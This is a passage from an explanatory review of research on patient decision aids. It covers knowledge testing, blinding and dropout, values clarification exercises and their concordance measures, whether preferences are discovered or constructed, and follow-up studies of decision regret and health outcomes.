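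Sometimes knowledge has little room to rise. In *Improving treatment decision-making in bipolar II disorder*, Fisher, Keast and colleagues (2020) tested a website for people choosing treatments to prevent further episodes of depression and hypomania, a milder form of mania. The control group used another good website, and 82% of them knew enough, compared with 91% of the aid group. Only 39% of the control group and 55% of the aid group made an informed choice about medication. Most of the others must therefore have known enough but made a choice that did not match their attitude.

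This is the only trial here in which an aid may have improved the match between values and choice, but the evidence is weak. The odds of an informed choice about medication were 1.94 times as high with the aid (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 4.63), so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a small harm. About half of the 196 participants had dropped out by the time this was measured, and only 23% of those given the aid completed any of its values exercises. Fisher and colleagues designed the trial to test whether people would use the website, and they treat these results as preliminary.

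### When better knowledge is a real gain

A decision aid can change what people want and what they do in important ways without changing the proportion whose choices match their values. If knowledge changes but this proportion does not, the aid may still have affected more than knowledge.

Suppose the knee patient believes that an artificial joint lasts forever, so she favours surgery and books it. She then reads a decision aid, learns that the joint may wear out, decides she would rather wait, and cancels the operation. Her choice matches her attitude both times, so a researcher who looked only at matching would record no change, even though the aid helped her avoid an operation she had wanted only because of a mistake.

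Something similar seems to have happened in the Australian trial. The share of people with a positive attitude was 14 percentage points lower with the aid, and the share who did the test was 16 points lower (59% compared with 75%). Smith and colleagues suggest that people became less keen once they learned how small the benefit was for any one person. Since attitudes and behaviour moved together, the match between them stayed about the same.

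After correcting for chance, the match between people's attitudes and their choices may have improved slightly. Across everyone in the trial, raw matching was 63% in the control group and 59% in the aid group. Chance would have produced about 58% and 50%, with the lower figure in the aid group because fewer people there liked the test and fewer took it. Cohen's kappa is therefore 0.12 without the aid and 0.18 with it. That difference is too small to mean much, but the slight fall in raw matching does not mean that the aid made people less likely to follow their attitudes.

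In Singapore, too, women chose differently after watching the video. The share who chose the newer blood test, which analyses DNA, rose from 19% to 30%, while the share who chose the older combined test fell from 43% to 29%. Concordance did not change, so a trial that reported only concordance would have missed this change in which tests women had.

The German bowel trial is harder to interpret. The brochure greatly improved knowledge, but attitudes hardly changed (93% positive compared with 97%) and the share who had been screened or planned to be did not change. People may have considered the true size of the benefit and still found screening worthwhile. If so, the brochure helped them by replacing a false reason for their choice with an accurate one. Or they may have learned the figures well enough to answer a questionnaire without using them to decide. Asking people why they chose screening,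 and whether the number of lives saved affected their choice, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Steckelberg and colleagues offer some reasons why uptake fell in Australia but not in Germany. The Australian researchers posted everyone a test kit, while the German programme did not send kits or invitations. The German volunteers were also unusually keen on screening, as 48% had taken a stool test in the three years before the trial, compared with 36% of the people who declined to take part.

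A gain in knowledge counts as an improvement in decisions only if the facts learned could lead some informed people to choose differently. If the knee patient learns which metal her new joint contains, she can answer one more question correctly, but her choice is no better unless she is allergic to that metal.

### Testing people on what the aid taught them

The researchers who write a decision aid usually also write the knowledge test, and they naturally ask about the facts they put in the aid. The German bowel trial provides an unusually clear view of this because Steckelberg and colleagues published the results for every question. Here are six of the eight:

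| Question | Correct with the brochure | Correct with the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Which disease the stool test looks for | 81% | 79% |
| What can cause a false positive result | 83% | 80% |
| Own risk of bowel cancer in the next ten years | 50% | 26% |
| How many people with a positive result have cancer | 47% | 22% |
| Which serious side effects colonoscopy can have | 56% | 13% |
| How many deaths screening prevents per 1,000 people | 39% | 4% |

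The two groups did about equally well on the first two questions. The decision aid gave the information needed to answer the other four, but the leaflet contained no figures for a person's own risk or benefit and only incomplete information on harms, so its readers had little chance of learning those answers.

Smith and colleagues' knowledge test gave up to 4 marks for concepts, such as knowing that screening sometimes misses cancers, and up to 8 for numbers. Both groups improved equally on the concepts and ended with almost identical averages (3.57 and 3.53). On the numbers, the aid group averaged 2.93 and the control group 0.58. The pass mark was 6, so nobody could pass on concepts alone, and the government booklet given to the control group stated only that screening could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer "by up to one third", without stating how large that risk was.

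This objection is fair if someone concludes from such a trial that an aid made people better at understanding medical evidence in general. It is much weaker as an objection to the aid itself, because a decision aid is meant to teach people the facts that bear on a decision, and testing people on those facts is the obvious way to find out whether it succeeded.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the missing facts mattered. Only 4% of the leaflet group chose the correct answer, which was one or two deaths prevented per 1,000 people. Random guessing among the five options would have been right about 20% of the time. Some people left the question blank, which counted as wrong, but this is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Most of those who answered must have believed that screening saves far more lives than it does. A person can reasonably want a test that prevents one or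 two deaths per 1,000 people, but her reason should not be a belief that it prevents 100.

A stronger design gives both groups a good aid and varies only one part of it. Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, did this with 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50. Both groups got a breast screening aid that covered deaths prevented and false alarms, but only one group's aid also covered overdetection (overdiagnosis). According to Reder and Kolip, women who got this information were more likely to know enough, and less likely to view screening positively or intend to be screened. Because the aids were otherwise identical, the difference must be due to the information on overdetection, not to better pictures, an extra worksheet or the novelty of getting an aid.

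The measured gain in knowledge also varies with how soon researchers test people. In Wong and colleagues' review, the average gain was 0.77 standard deviations when researchers tested women immediately and 0.15 when they waited. The trials differed in other ways, so forgetting may not explain the whole gap, but an immediate test probably measures in part how well people remember what they have just read.

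Even a well-designed question can give odd results. Reder and Kolip asked who is more likely to die of breast cancer, women who take part in screening or women who do not. Women who knew more overall were *less* likely to answer correctly. Reder and Kolip could not explain this and dropped the question from their statistical model of knowledge, although it concerns the main reason for screening.

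### Blinding and dropout

In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is getting the real treatment. This is called *blinding*, and it is hard to do when the treatment is a booklet or a video. The Cochrane reviewers could not tell whether participants and staff were blinded in 161 of the 209 trials, and they rated the risk of at least one type of bias as high in 34.

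Lack of blinding matters most for outcomes that participants rate themselves. A person who knows she has received a new aid may say she feels better informed because she thinks the researchers hope to hear it. Wanting to please them is not enough for her to give the correct number of deaths per 1,000. The laboratory records in the Australian trial are even less open to this bias, because an interviewer cannot influence whether somebody had already posted a sample two weeks earlier.

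Steckelberg and colleagues came closest to a blind trial. They told participants that the study compared two kinds of information and sent each person one of them, and the staff handling the questionnaires did not know who had received which. Smith and colleagues could not conceal the groups from their interviewers, although the interviewers read from a script. They point out that people who expected a phone call may have read the material more carefully than they would have at home with an ordinary invitation. This would apply to both groups, but it could make the aid look more effective than it would be in everyday use.

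In Reder and Kolip's trial, each group began with about 450 women in the analysis, but only about 283 in the aid group answered the second knowledge test, compared with about 389 in the control group. The women in the aid group had to work through the aid first, and those who found it dull or difficult may have given up. If so, the researchers compared the more persistent women in the aid group with nearly all of the control group, and some of the gap between 67% and 31% may be due to the uneven dropout. The German bowel trial's result is more convincing because dropout was similar in its two groups.

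### What a randomised trial can establish

In a randomised trial with little dropout and a fair comparison, a difference in scores is strong evidence that the aid caused it. A survey gives much weaker evidence, because people who happen to read decision aids may know more than those who don't only because they are better educated or more interested in their health.

However, these trials test the whole aid, so they do not identify which part worked. The Australian aid included a worksheet to help people clarify their values, but 78% of people in both groups had a perfect score for values clarity. The worksheet may have had no effect, or most people may already have felt clear about their values. To find out, researchers have to compare aids with and without such exercises.

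Randomisation also does not make the score a better measure of a person's values. The Cochrane reviewers' high certainty that aids lower scores on the values clarity subscale applies to the effect on people's answers, not to whether people understand what matters to them. More trials with the same questionnaire would not show whether they do.

Suppose that 60% of people like a screening test and 60% take it, but that liking it and taking it are unrelated. By chance, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% will make a choice that matches their attitude. Researchers then randomise half of these people to see a glossy advertisement, after which 90% of that half like the test and 90% take it, still with no relation between the two. Now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them make a choice that matches their attitude. The trial would correctly show that the advertisement raised concordance by 30 percentage points,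 although it made nobody more likely to act on what they care about.

Kappa would be zero in both groups, which would expose the problem with this advertisement. But if an advertisement gave people false reasons to like the test, and those who believed them took it, their attitudes and choices would agree far more often than chance predicts, so kappa would miss the problem. Only the knowledge test could reveal it, and only if it included a question about the false claim.

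## Experiments on clarifying values

Researchers call a decision aid's values exercise a *values clarification method*. To test whether the exercise makes a difference, they give one group an aid with it and another group the same aid without it, or they give two groups different exercises.

### The main methods

The knee patient might use any of these six:

| Method | What she does |
|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists "less pain" as a reason for surgery and "long recovery" as a reason against it, and marks the reasons that matter to her |
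| Rating | Gives pain relief 9 out of 10 and avoiding a long recovery 8 out of 10 |
| Ranking | Puts pain relief first, staying at home second and avoiding complications third |
| Allocation of points | Divides 100 points among the same three goals, for example 40, 35 and 25 |
| Conjoint analysis | Compares pairs of unnamed treatments, such as one with great pain relief and a long recovery and one with some relief and no recovery, while software estimates how much each feature matters to her |
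| Multicriteria decision analysis | Rates or weights her goals, and a formula then calculates how well each treatment fits them |

Rating is the easiest, but many people give several goals a 10, as in the osteoarthritis survey. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 patients in family practices about care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Patients' ratings were barely related to the treatment they said they would want. The researchers conclude that patients do not recognise that they may have to trade one goal for another. That may be unfair to the patients, because someone who badly wants both goals has no way to show on a rating scale that she knows they conflict.

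Ranking makes a patient put one goal above another, but not say by how much. Allocating a fixed number of points makes her do both, because every point she gives to pain relief has to come from another goal.

In conjoint analysis, a patient judges whole treatments instead of separate goals. *Older Cancer Patients' User Experiences With Web-Based Health Information Tools* describes an exercise in which people with rectal cancer compared ten pairs of scenarios on a seven-point scale. One scenario included a 65 in 100 chance of faecal incontinence. In *adaptive* conjoint analysis, the software uses a patient's earlier answers to choose pairs she should find nearly equal, so each new answer is informative.

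### A multicriteria calculation

Suppose the knee patient has divided her 100 points as in the table above, and is considering painkillers as well as surgery and physiotherapy. Each treatment gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it serves each goal. The simplest formula is the arithmetic behind the concordance score described earlier, with points instead of ratings:

total = Σ (points × score) / 100

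With invented scores, the result is this ranking:

| Treatment | Pain relief (40 points) | Staying at home (35 points) | Avoiding complications (25 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 40 | 90 | 100 | 72.5 |
| Painkillers | 50 | 100 | 60 | 70.0 |
| Surgery | 90 | 10 | 50 | 52.0 |

Her neighbour, who wants to walk in the hills, gives the goals 80, 5 and 15 points. With the same scores, surgery comes first for him with 80, followed by painkillers with 54 and physiotherapy with 51.5.

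The knee patient's lowest-ranked option is secure, but her top-ranked option changes from physiotherapy to painkillers if she moves ten points from avoiding complications to pain relief. Painkillers then score 69 and physiotherapy 66.5. Few people could say with confidence whether avoiding complications deserves 25 points or 15.

The formula also allows enough strength in one respect to offset any weakness in another. But if nobody else can look after her husband, no amount of pain relief makes up for a long recovery.

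### The 2021 meta-analysis

Witteman and colleagues' 2021 review covered randomised trials of 43 values clarification methods. Participants faced a real decision in 22 of the trials and an imagined one in 18, and in three this was unclear. Only 12 trials reported values concordance, although improving it is a main purpose of these methods.

In the 11 trials the reviewers could pool, people who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make a discordant choice than people who did not (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), so about one person in 25 benefited. In the 14 trials with complete DCS results, the exercises lowered scores by 0.20 standard deviations, which is about 3 points out of 100 if scores vary as much as they did in the 2024 experiment described below.

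Multicriteria decision analysis did better on concordance than the other methods (P = 0.01). However, much of this advantage probably comes from one research team's experiments on an imaginary colon cancer. Those experiments are the only trials of decision analysis for which the review's summaries report a rise in concordance. The same lead author's trial about flu vaccination for children found no effect.

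It is also unclear why multicriteria analysis would work better. The obvious explanation is that it shows people which option fits their values, but the evidence for this is mixed. Across all the methods, Witteman and colleagues found no significant difference in concordance between those that showed users the implications of their values and those that did not. But in five studies that compared methods directly, methods with explicit feedback did somewhat better.

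The reviewers also could not tell whether the values people acted on were informed, because some trials did not measure knowledge. Talking things over with a doctor or someone else did not produce strong results in the trials, though some researchers think it is the best method for complicated decisions.

### The colon cancer experiments

*What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* (Witteman, Julien and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 strategies in six online experiments with a total of 6,694 US adults. All participants faced the same imaginary decision.

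In the largest experiment, with 2,033 people, the researchers first asked participants whether they would rather die or have a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. Participants then imagined having colon cancer and choosing between two operations. One carried a 4% chance of a colostomy, and the other an additional 4% chance of death. Because the chances were equal, a person's first answer determined which operation they should choose. Someone who would rather have a colostomy than die, for example, should choose the first operation.

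Some participants chose an operation immediately. The others first used two sliders to show how much they wanted to avoid a colostomy and how much they wanted to avoid death. For some, the sliders were linked, so raising one lowered the other. Some also saw two bars that rose and fell with the sliders to show how well each operation matched their answers.

| Exercise | Discordant choices |
|---|---|
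| None | 22% |
| Separate sliders | 23% |
| Linked sliders | 17% |
| Separate sliders, with bars showing fit | 18% |
| Linked sliders, with bars showing fit | 14% |

Across the experiments, rating scales and lists of pros and cons made people feel better about their choices (lower decisional conflict) but did not make the choices fit their values any better (concordance). Someone who measured only decisional conflict would have recommended both methods. Witteman and colleagues conclude that decisional conflict is not an appropriate proxy for concordance.

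The researchers used an imaginary and unusually simple decision. It was imaginary for ethical reasons, because they thought some of the strategies might lead to worse decisions. The knee patient cannot deduce her treatment from one earlier answer, because she has several goals and the treatments differ in how likely they are to achieve each one. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an exercise can prevent a slip in reasoning than that it can help someone with a decision as hard as hers.

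### Better concordance without greater clarity

Yılmaz and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*. They asked 282 Dutch people with current or past cancer other than lung cancer to imagine having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and a form of radiotherapy. One group only read the information. A second group also ranked six features of the treatments. A third group judged 12 pairs of unnamed treatments in an adaptive conjoint exercise, then saw which features mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

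| | No exercise | Ranking | Conjoint exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt clarity about values (100 is clearest) | 82 | 85 | 81 |
| DCS score (100 is most conflict) | 20 | 21 | 25 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and people who had done no exercise already felt so clear that there was little room to improve. But the conjoint exercise lowered decisional conflict for people who thought they were bad with numbers and raised it for those who thought they were good with them.

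Concordance was higher with the conjoint exercise than with no exercise, where the odds of a concordant preference were 0.42 times those in the conjoint group (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.79). Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that concordance may reflect people's "true" clarity better than self-reports do, because reading about the treatments may have made everyone feel clear.

But the researchers measured concordance differently across the groups. They took each person's most important feature from the software's estimates in the conjoint group and from a ranking in the other two. The conjoint exercise may have helped people choose what suited them, or the software may have identified their top feature more accurately. The ranking group and the group with no exercise, the only two measured the same way, did not differ significantly (P = 0.47). Even that comparison is imperfect, because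 people in the group with no exercise ranked the features after stating which treatment they preferred, and may have adjusted the ranking to fit.

### The circularity objection

A high concordance score is especially hard to interpret when a tool tells people what to choose. The problem arises in a trial with these steps:

1. The user rates what matters to her.
2. The tool calculates which option best fits her ratings.
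3. The tool shows her that option.
4. Researchers use the same ratings to work out which option she ought to choose.
5. They count her choice as concordant if she chooses that option.

Anyone who accepts whatever the screen shows counts as concordant, so a rise in concordance may mean that the tool helped people see what suits them, or only that they did what it suggested.

Suppose participants move the sliders at random and then choose between two treatments. Without advice, half of them will choose the treatment that fits their ratings by chance. If the tool shows which treatment fits best and 30% of the other half switch to it, concordance rises from 50% to 65%, even though the ratings contain no information about anyone's values.

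Witteman and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2021 review, suggesting that multicriteria analysis may have an advantage because its process is similar to the outcome being measured. Following the tool can still be reasonable. If the knee patient's points express what she cares about and the scores are accurate, the tool does a calculation she would struggle to do in her head. But her concordance score would be just as high if her points were careless, so it is not evidence that they reflect her values.

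The objection does not apply equally to every experiment. Yılmaz and colleagues left out step 3, since they never showed people which treatment fitted. In the largest colon cancer experiment, the researchers left out step 4, because they compared choices with an answer people had given before they used the sliders. Linked sliders also reduced discordance from 23% to 17% without bars to recommend an operation, so obedience to a recommendation cannot explain that reduction, although the sliders may have reminded people of their earlier answer. Adding the bars lowered discordance by another 3 to 5 percentage points, which could reflect either better reasoning or compliance.

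### A tool built to nudge

Some designers want their tool to influence the choice. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014) describe the Dynamic Computer Interactive Decision Application in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*. They wanted to use decision analysis "more covertly" than tools that openly tell the patient which option is best.

The user begins by dividing points among the features of the treatments, using sliders linked to a pie chart. She then reads about each feature, starting with the one she gave the most points, and rates each treatment on it. A summary then lists her most important features first, in the tallest rows, with lighter shading for the treatments she rated better. For each treatment, the program multiplies each feature's points by the treatment's score and adds the results, as in the calculation above. It preselects the treatment with the highest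 total, but she can choose another.

Twenty healthy volunteers imagined having knee osteoarthritis, sleep apnoea or lung cancer, and used an ordinary decision aid, then the DCIDA version. Seven changed their choice (35%, although the article gives 25%). The share of time they spent looking at their most important feature, measured with an eye tracker, rose from 18% to 30%. Their average uncertainty fell from 50 to 38 out of 100. Four said they felt nudged, but they did not seem to mind.

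Since everyone used the ordinary aid first, some may have changed their minds only because they had read the information twice. Bansback and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not know whether the people who switched made a better choice.

The best argument for DCIDA is that no layout is neutral. The volunteers spent 23% of their time on the top feature in the summary and 13% on the bottom one. Since any order will influence users, it may as well reflect their own priorities. DCIDA's weakness is that users divide their points before they read the details. If the knee patient gives complications only five points because she has never heard of blood clots, the program will put the facts about them in a narrow row at the bottom. Although she can go back and change her points, the layout gives her less reason to do so.

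### Telling self-knowledge from compliance

Researchers could separate the two explanations by judging the choice against a standard that does not depend on the ratings the tool uses.

One way is to use *separate ratings*. An interviewer who has not seen the tool's result could ask the knee patient what matters to her, and researchers could compare her choice with those answers. The colon cancer experiment did something similar with its opening question. The separate questions should not be too close to the tool's in wording or time, or people may repeat their answers just to seem consistent.

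Researchers can also test self-knowledge directly. In *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options and then reported how much weight they believed they had given each feature. Because the researchers had varied the features, they could estimate the weights from the choices and compare them with the reports. If a values exercise improves self-knowledge, people who have done it should more accurately report the weights they used in a new set of choices, even when they see no recommendation.

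With *delayed ratings*, researchers ask patients to rate their values again some weeks later, when they can no longer see the tool's result. If a patient only followed that result, her choice should fit her later ratings less well than her first ones. But by then she may have adjusted her ratings to suit the choice.

*Deliberately wrong advice* would be the most revealing test. After people rate their goals, the tool would show a random half of them the best-fitting option and the other half the worst-fitting one, while a third group would get no advice. Here are two invented sets of results:

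| Advice | Best-fitting option chosen, if people comply | Best-fitting option chosen, if people judge the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Correct | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong | 55% | 68% |

An ordinary trial would compare only the first two rows and could not distinguish the two cases. The last row shows whether people can recognise advice that does not suit them. None of the experiments above included such a group. Including one would be unethical with real patients who might act on the advice, so researchers would have to use imaginary decisions and explain the deception afterwards.

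Even real self-knowledge does not guarantee a better decision. In *Promoting Reflection on Medical Maximizing-Minimizing Preferences May Create Undesired Effects on Decisions*, Zikmund-Fisher, Shaffer and Scherer (2021) told people whether they generally lean towards more or less medical care and asked them to reflect on the pros and cons of that tendency. The decisions they studied had a clear medical recommendation, and the paper's title suggests that reflection may have done harm in these cases.

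### Should decision aids clarify values at all?

In *Rethinking the Objectives of Decision Aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) questioned two of the field's main aims. They agreed that clarifying values is central to deciding under uncertainty, but doubted that the decision aids designed so far could or should do it. They wanted several ethical and methodological questions answered before anyone routinely recommended values exercises. They also called the aim of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and proposed dropping it.

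Wendy Nelson had also taken part in a public debate in 2006 with Annette O'Connor, who wrote the DCS, and others. *Are patient decision aids the best way to improve clinical decision making?* (Holmes-Rovner, Nelson and colleagues, 2007) reports on the debate, after which the audience voted and split about evenly. In the same journal issue, *Patient Decision Aids to Support Clinical Decision Making* (McCaffery, Irwig and Bossuyt, 2007) challenged the view that decision aids are better than usual care.

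Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, tried to reconcile the two sides. In their view, some researchers judge decisions by *coherence*, such as whether a choice fits the patient's stated values, while others judge them by *correspondence* with something external, such as the patient's later health or quality of life. They want trials to measure both, because a coherent choice can still turn out badly for the patient.

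In one of their examples, a man with prostate cancer has to weigh a small chance that the cancer will spread against a large chance that surgery will leave him impotent or incontinent. To rate these outcomes, he must predict how he would feel living with them, and people are often bad at this. Patients on dialysis, for example, report a better quality of life than healthy people expect them to have. The man might rate incontinence as unbearable and choose to avoid surgery. His choice would score as perfectly concordant with his values, even though he would have got used to being incontinent.

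Later experiments support Nelson and colleagues more on decisional conflict than on values exercises. The colon cancer experiments showed that an exercise can lower decisional conflict without improving the choice, but also that some exercises do improve it. Angela Fagerlin co-wrote the 2007 critique, the papers reporting those experiments, and the 2021 review. The review recommends including a values exercise in every decision aid, and still recommends that researchers report decisional conflict.

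### Are values found or formed?

Witteman and colleagues list helping people retrieve values from long-term memory as one purpose of these exercises. This assumes that the values are already there. But many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result.

The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in the 1970s. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second. If each bet had a fixed value for them, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. Shaffer and Hulsey conclude that values exercises may help to "determine preferences — not discover them".

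Medical decisions seem especially open to this. The knee patient has never had an artificial joint, whereas a shopper learns which bread she likes by buying it every week. Bansback, Bryan and colleagues (2011) argue that patients lack well-formed values for such unfamiliar outcomes and need to make tradeoffs to form them.

A trial by Pignone and colleagues, included in the 2021 review, compared ways of clarifying values among men aged 50 to 70 who were considering prostate cancer screening. Men who rated and ranked the features of screening put more importance on the chance of dying. Slightly fewer of those who chose between whole options named it as the most important feature. The method did not affect how many men intended to be screened. Because the researchers assigned the methods at random, the exercises must have changed what men reported as important, or at least how they reported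 it.

The order of information also matters. Bansback and colleagues cite a study of women at high risk of breast cancer who were considering tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk. Women who read about its harms first thought more favourably of it than women who read about its benefits first. A values exercise can also change people's views of an option. *A Behavior-Theoretic Evaluation of Values Clarification on Parental Beliefs and Intentions* (Paquin, Peinado and colleagues, 2018) tested one with 1,000 current and prospective parents considering genome sequencing for a newborn. The exercise weakened their beliefs against sequencing.

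These results are consistent with patients having values before they start an exercise. The knee patient, for example, already cared about her husband. But she may not have a settled view of how much pain she would put up with to avoid a month away from him, which she needs in order to assign points or weights. An exercise may therefore reveal some of her values and help form others.

If a patient forms part of her answer during the exercise, researchers cannot check that part against an earlier answer, but they can check the conditions under which she formed it, such as whether the information was accurate and whether the tool steered her. They can also repeat the exercise with different people in a different order or format. If the average weights barely change, designers have less reason to worry that the order or format produced them.

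### Values that shift to fit a choice

People may also change what they value after they choose. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two as a gift, and asked them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Similarly, a patient who has booked surgery might start to care less about a long recovery.

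In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this kind of experiment is flawed because ratings are imprecise. Suppose the knee patient's usual rating for avoiding surgery is 8, but on Monday she happens to say 6. On Tuesday she chooses physiotherapy, and on Wednesday she says 8. Her value seems to have moved towards her choice, but Monday's rating was too low and her choice reflected her usual value. Chen and Risen found a similar pattern when people gave both ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused it.

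Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the flaw in the same year with a "blind" choice. They showed people meaningless symbols but led them to believe they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too quickly to read. People later rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly, but not when a computer had chosen for them. Their choices could not have reflected existing preferences, so the act of choosing must have changed their preferences, although the effect was small.

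The change can begin before people decide. Dan Simon and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between two job offers that differed in features such as salary and commute. As people leaned towards one job, they began to rate its good features as more important and its bad features as less important.

The timing of ratings therefore matters. If researchers ask about values after the choice, as the Romanian researchers did in their prenatal screening study, patients' stated values may match the choice only because they have already made it. Asking beforehand is safer, unless the patient is already leaning one way.

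The experiment with deliberately wrong advice could help here too. Because the tool would assign the advice at random, people steered towards surgery and people steered towards physiotherapy should start with the same values on average. If, a month later, the first group cares less than the second about avoiding surgery, imprecise ratings cannot explain the difference. The advice, or the choice that followed from it, must have changed what people say they value.

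## Follow-up studies of regret, health and stability

If an informed choice that matches a person's values is a better choice, people who make one should be more likely to approve of it later. Researchers have mostly checked for this by asking patients, weeks or months afterwards, whether they regret their decision. Some have also compared patients' later health, and others have asked seriously ill patients the same questions several times to see whether their preferences last.

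### The Decision Regret Scale

The usual questionnaire is the Decision Regret Scale. The developers' web page, Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale*, says it measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. Patients rate how much they agree, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise.

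*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) explains the scoring. Researchers subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25, reverse the results for the statements about regret and harm, and average the five results. A score of 0 means no regret and 100 means the most regret. Changing one answer by one step moves the score by 5 points.

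There is no agreed cut-off for a worrying score. Researchers often treat scores above 25 as substantial regret, but a patient who answers "agree" to the three favourable statements and "disagree" to the other two scores 25. If she is neutral about one of the five, she scores 30, which Becerra-Perez and colleagues class as "moderate to strong" regret.

PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a guide for researchers, recommends waiting to use the regret scale until the person can reflect on the effects of the decision, and advises against using it for an ongoing process such as a treatment plan. The scale therefore suits a decision to have a knee replacement better than a decision to continue physiotherapy, which the patient can reconsider at every appointment.

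*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested the scale on four groups of patients. Cronbach's alpha was 0.81 to 0.92, and people with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (r = −0.40 to −0.60) and had more decisional conflict (r = 0.31 to 0.52). Like the tests of the Decisional Conflict Scale, this study compared feelings with other feelings, so it does not show that people with low regret scores had chosen well.

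Regret varies greatly between groups of patients. When Becerra-Perez and colleagues phoned 258 people two weeks after a visit to a family doctor, the average regret score was 11.7, and 43% had no regret. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports a Canadian survey of 1,373 people in which the average was 28.8 and half scored above 25. Many of the first group had made routine decisions about follow-up care, while the second group rated the most difficult decision they had faced.

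### Orthopaedic patients six months later

The best-known follow-up study of decision quality is *Informed, Patient-Centered Decisions Associated with Better Health Outcomes in Orthopedics* (Sepucha, Atlas and colleagues, 2018). It followed new patients at one academic medical centre who had knee or hip osteoarthritis, a herniated disc, or spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal). A week after seeing a specialist, 652 of 926 patients (70.3%) filled in a survey on their knowledge, preferred treatment and quality of life. Six months later, 551 of 648 (85%) filled in a second survey, which also covered satisfaction and regret. About half (49%) had surgery.

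Of these patients, 37.4% made an informed, patient-centred decision, meaning they knew enough and received the treatment they preferred. They had better quality of life, higher satisfaction and less regret than the others. An earlier conference report on the same study, *Shared Decision Making in Orthopedic Care Enhances Health Outcomes*, gives slightly different figures, including unadjusted differences in health.

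| | Conference report | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, patient-centred decisions | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| General quality of life (1 is full health) | 0.06 better | 0.05 better |
| Knee score, out of 100 | 4.72 better | 4.22 better |
| Hip score, out of 100 | 2.93 better | 4.46 better |
| Back score, out of 100 | 7.59 better | 6.01 better |

In the conference report, 71% of patients who made informed, patient-centred decisions were very or extremely satisfied with their treatment, compared with 35% of the others. The figures for regret were 5.2% and 15.0%. These appear to be the percentages of patients who had regret. If so, 85% of those whose decisions fell short of the standard had none.

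Sepucha and colleagues measured knowledge and preferences before the patients knew how their treatment would turn out, so a good result could not have made someone appear well informed. But the patients may have differed in other ways. For example, a woman with serious heart disease might want a new knee when her surgeon considers the operation too dangerous. She would count as not having received her preferred treatment, and six months later she would likely be in worse health than most other patients. The researchers adjusted for factors including patients' initial quality of life, age and treatment, but these adjustments can miss part of her extra risk.

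*DECIDE-OA*, a trial that compared decision aids for osteoarthritis, provides a partial check on these results. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Shared Decision-Making Tied to Better Outcomes in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* describes an analysis of 845 trial patients, all of whom received an aid. Knee patients who made informed, patient-centred decisions had 2.3 times the odds of no regret compared with other knee patients, and their knee scores improved by 4.9 points more. Among hip patients, such decisions did not predict less regret or better hip scores.

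The hospital's researchers suggest that hip replacement works so well that better decisions can do little to improve results. They also suggest a "preference effect", in which people do better with a treatment partly because they wanted it. If so, giving patients their preferred treatment could improve their health even when another treatment would have suited their goals just as well.

### A survey after surgery

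In *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, researchers mailed questionnaires to 875 people who had surgery at four hospitals and analysed 646 replies. The median reply came 155 days after the operation. The researchers also had health scores from before and after surgery but did not measure regret.

Among people with a new hip or knee, those who had made informed, patient-centred decisions improved more than other patients in physical health (by 0.95 standard deviations) and physical function (by 0.51), although the article describes the improvements as small. Their mental health improved no more than other patients'. Among spine patients, those who had made such decisions improved less in physical function, by 0.62 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that this unexpected result may have come from surveying only people who had surgery.

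This survey is weaker evidence than the 2018 study because patients stated their preference after the operation. As in the Romanian prenatal study, a good result may have made their answers more favourable, so the result may explain the classification rather than the classification explaining the result. Answers did not depend on how long ago the operation was, but everyone replied at least four weeks after surgery, when many would already have had some idea of how it had gone.

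### The pooled trials

Randomised trials avoid these problems because chance determines who gets a decision aid. In 22 trials with 3,707 participants, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* found no difference in regret. Regret scores were 1.23 points lower on a 100-point scale with an aid, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher. A 1.23-point difference is about what would result if one patient in four answered one question slightly more favourably and all other answers stayed the same.

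The Cochrane review treats regret as a possible adverse outcome of decision aids. Aids make patients more aware of what can go wrong and more likely to take part in the decision, and either effect might have led patients to blame themselves. The trials show no sign of this on average, which is reassuring as a check for harm.

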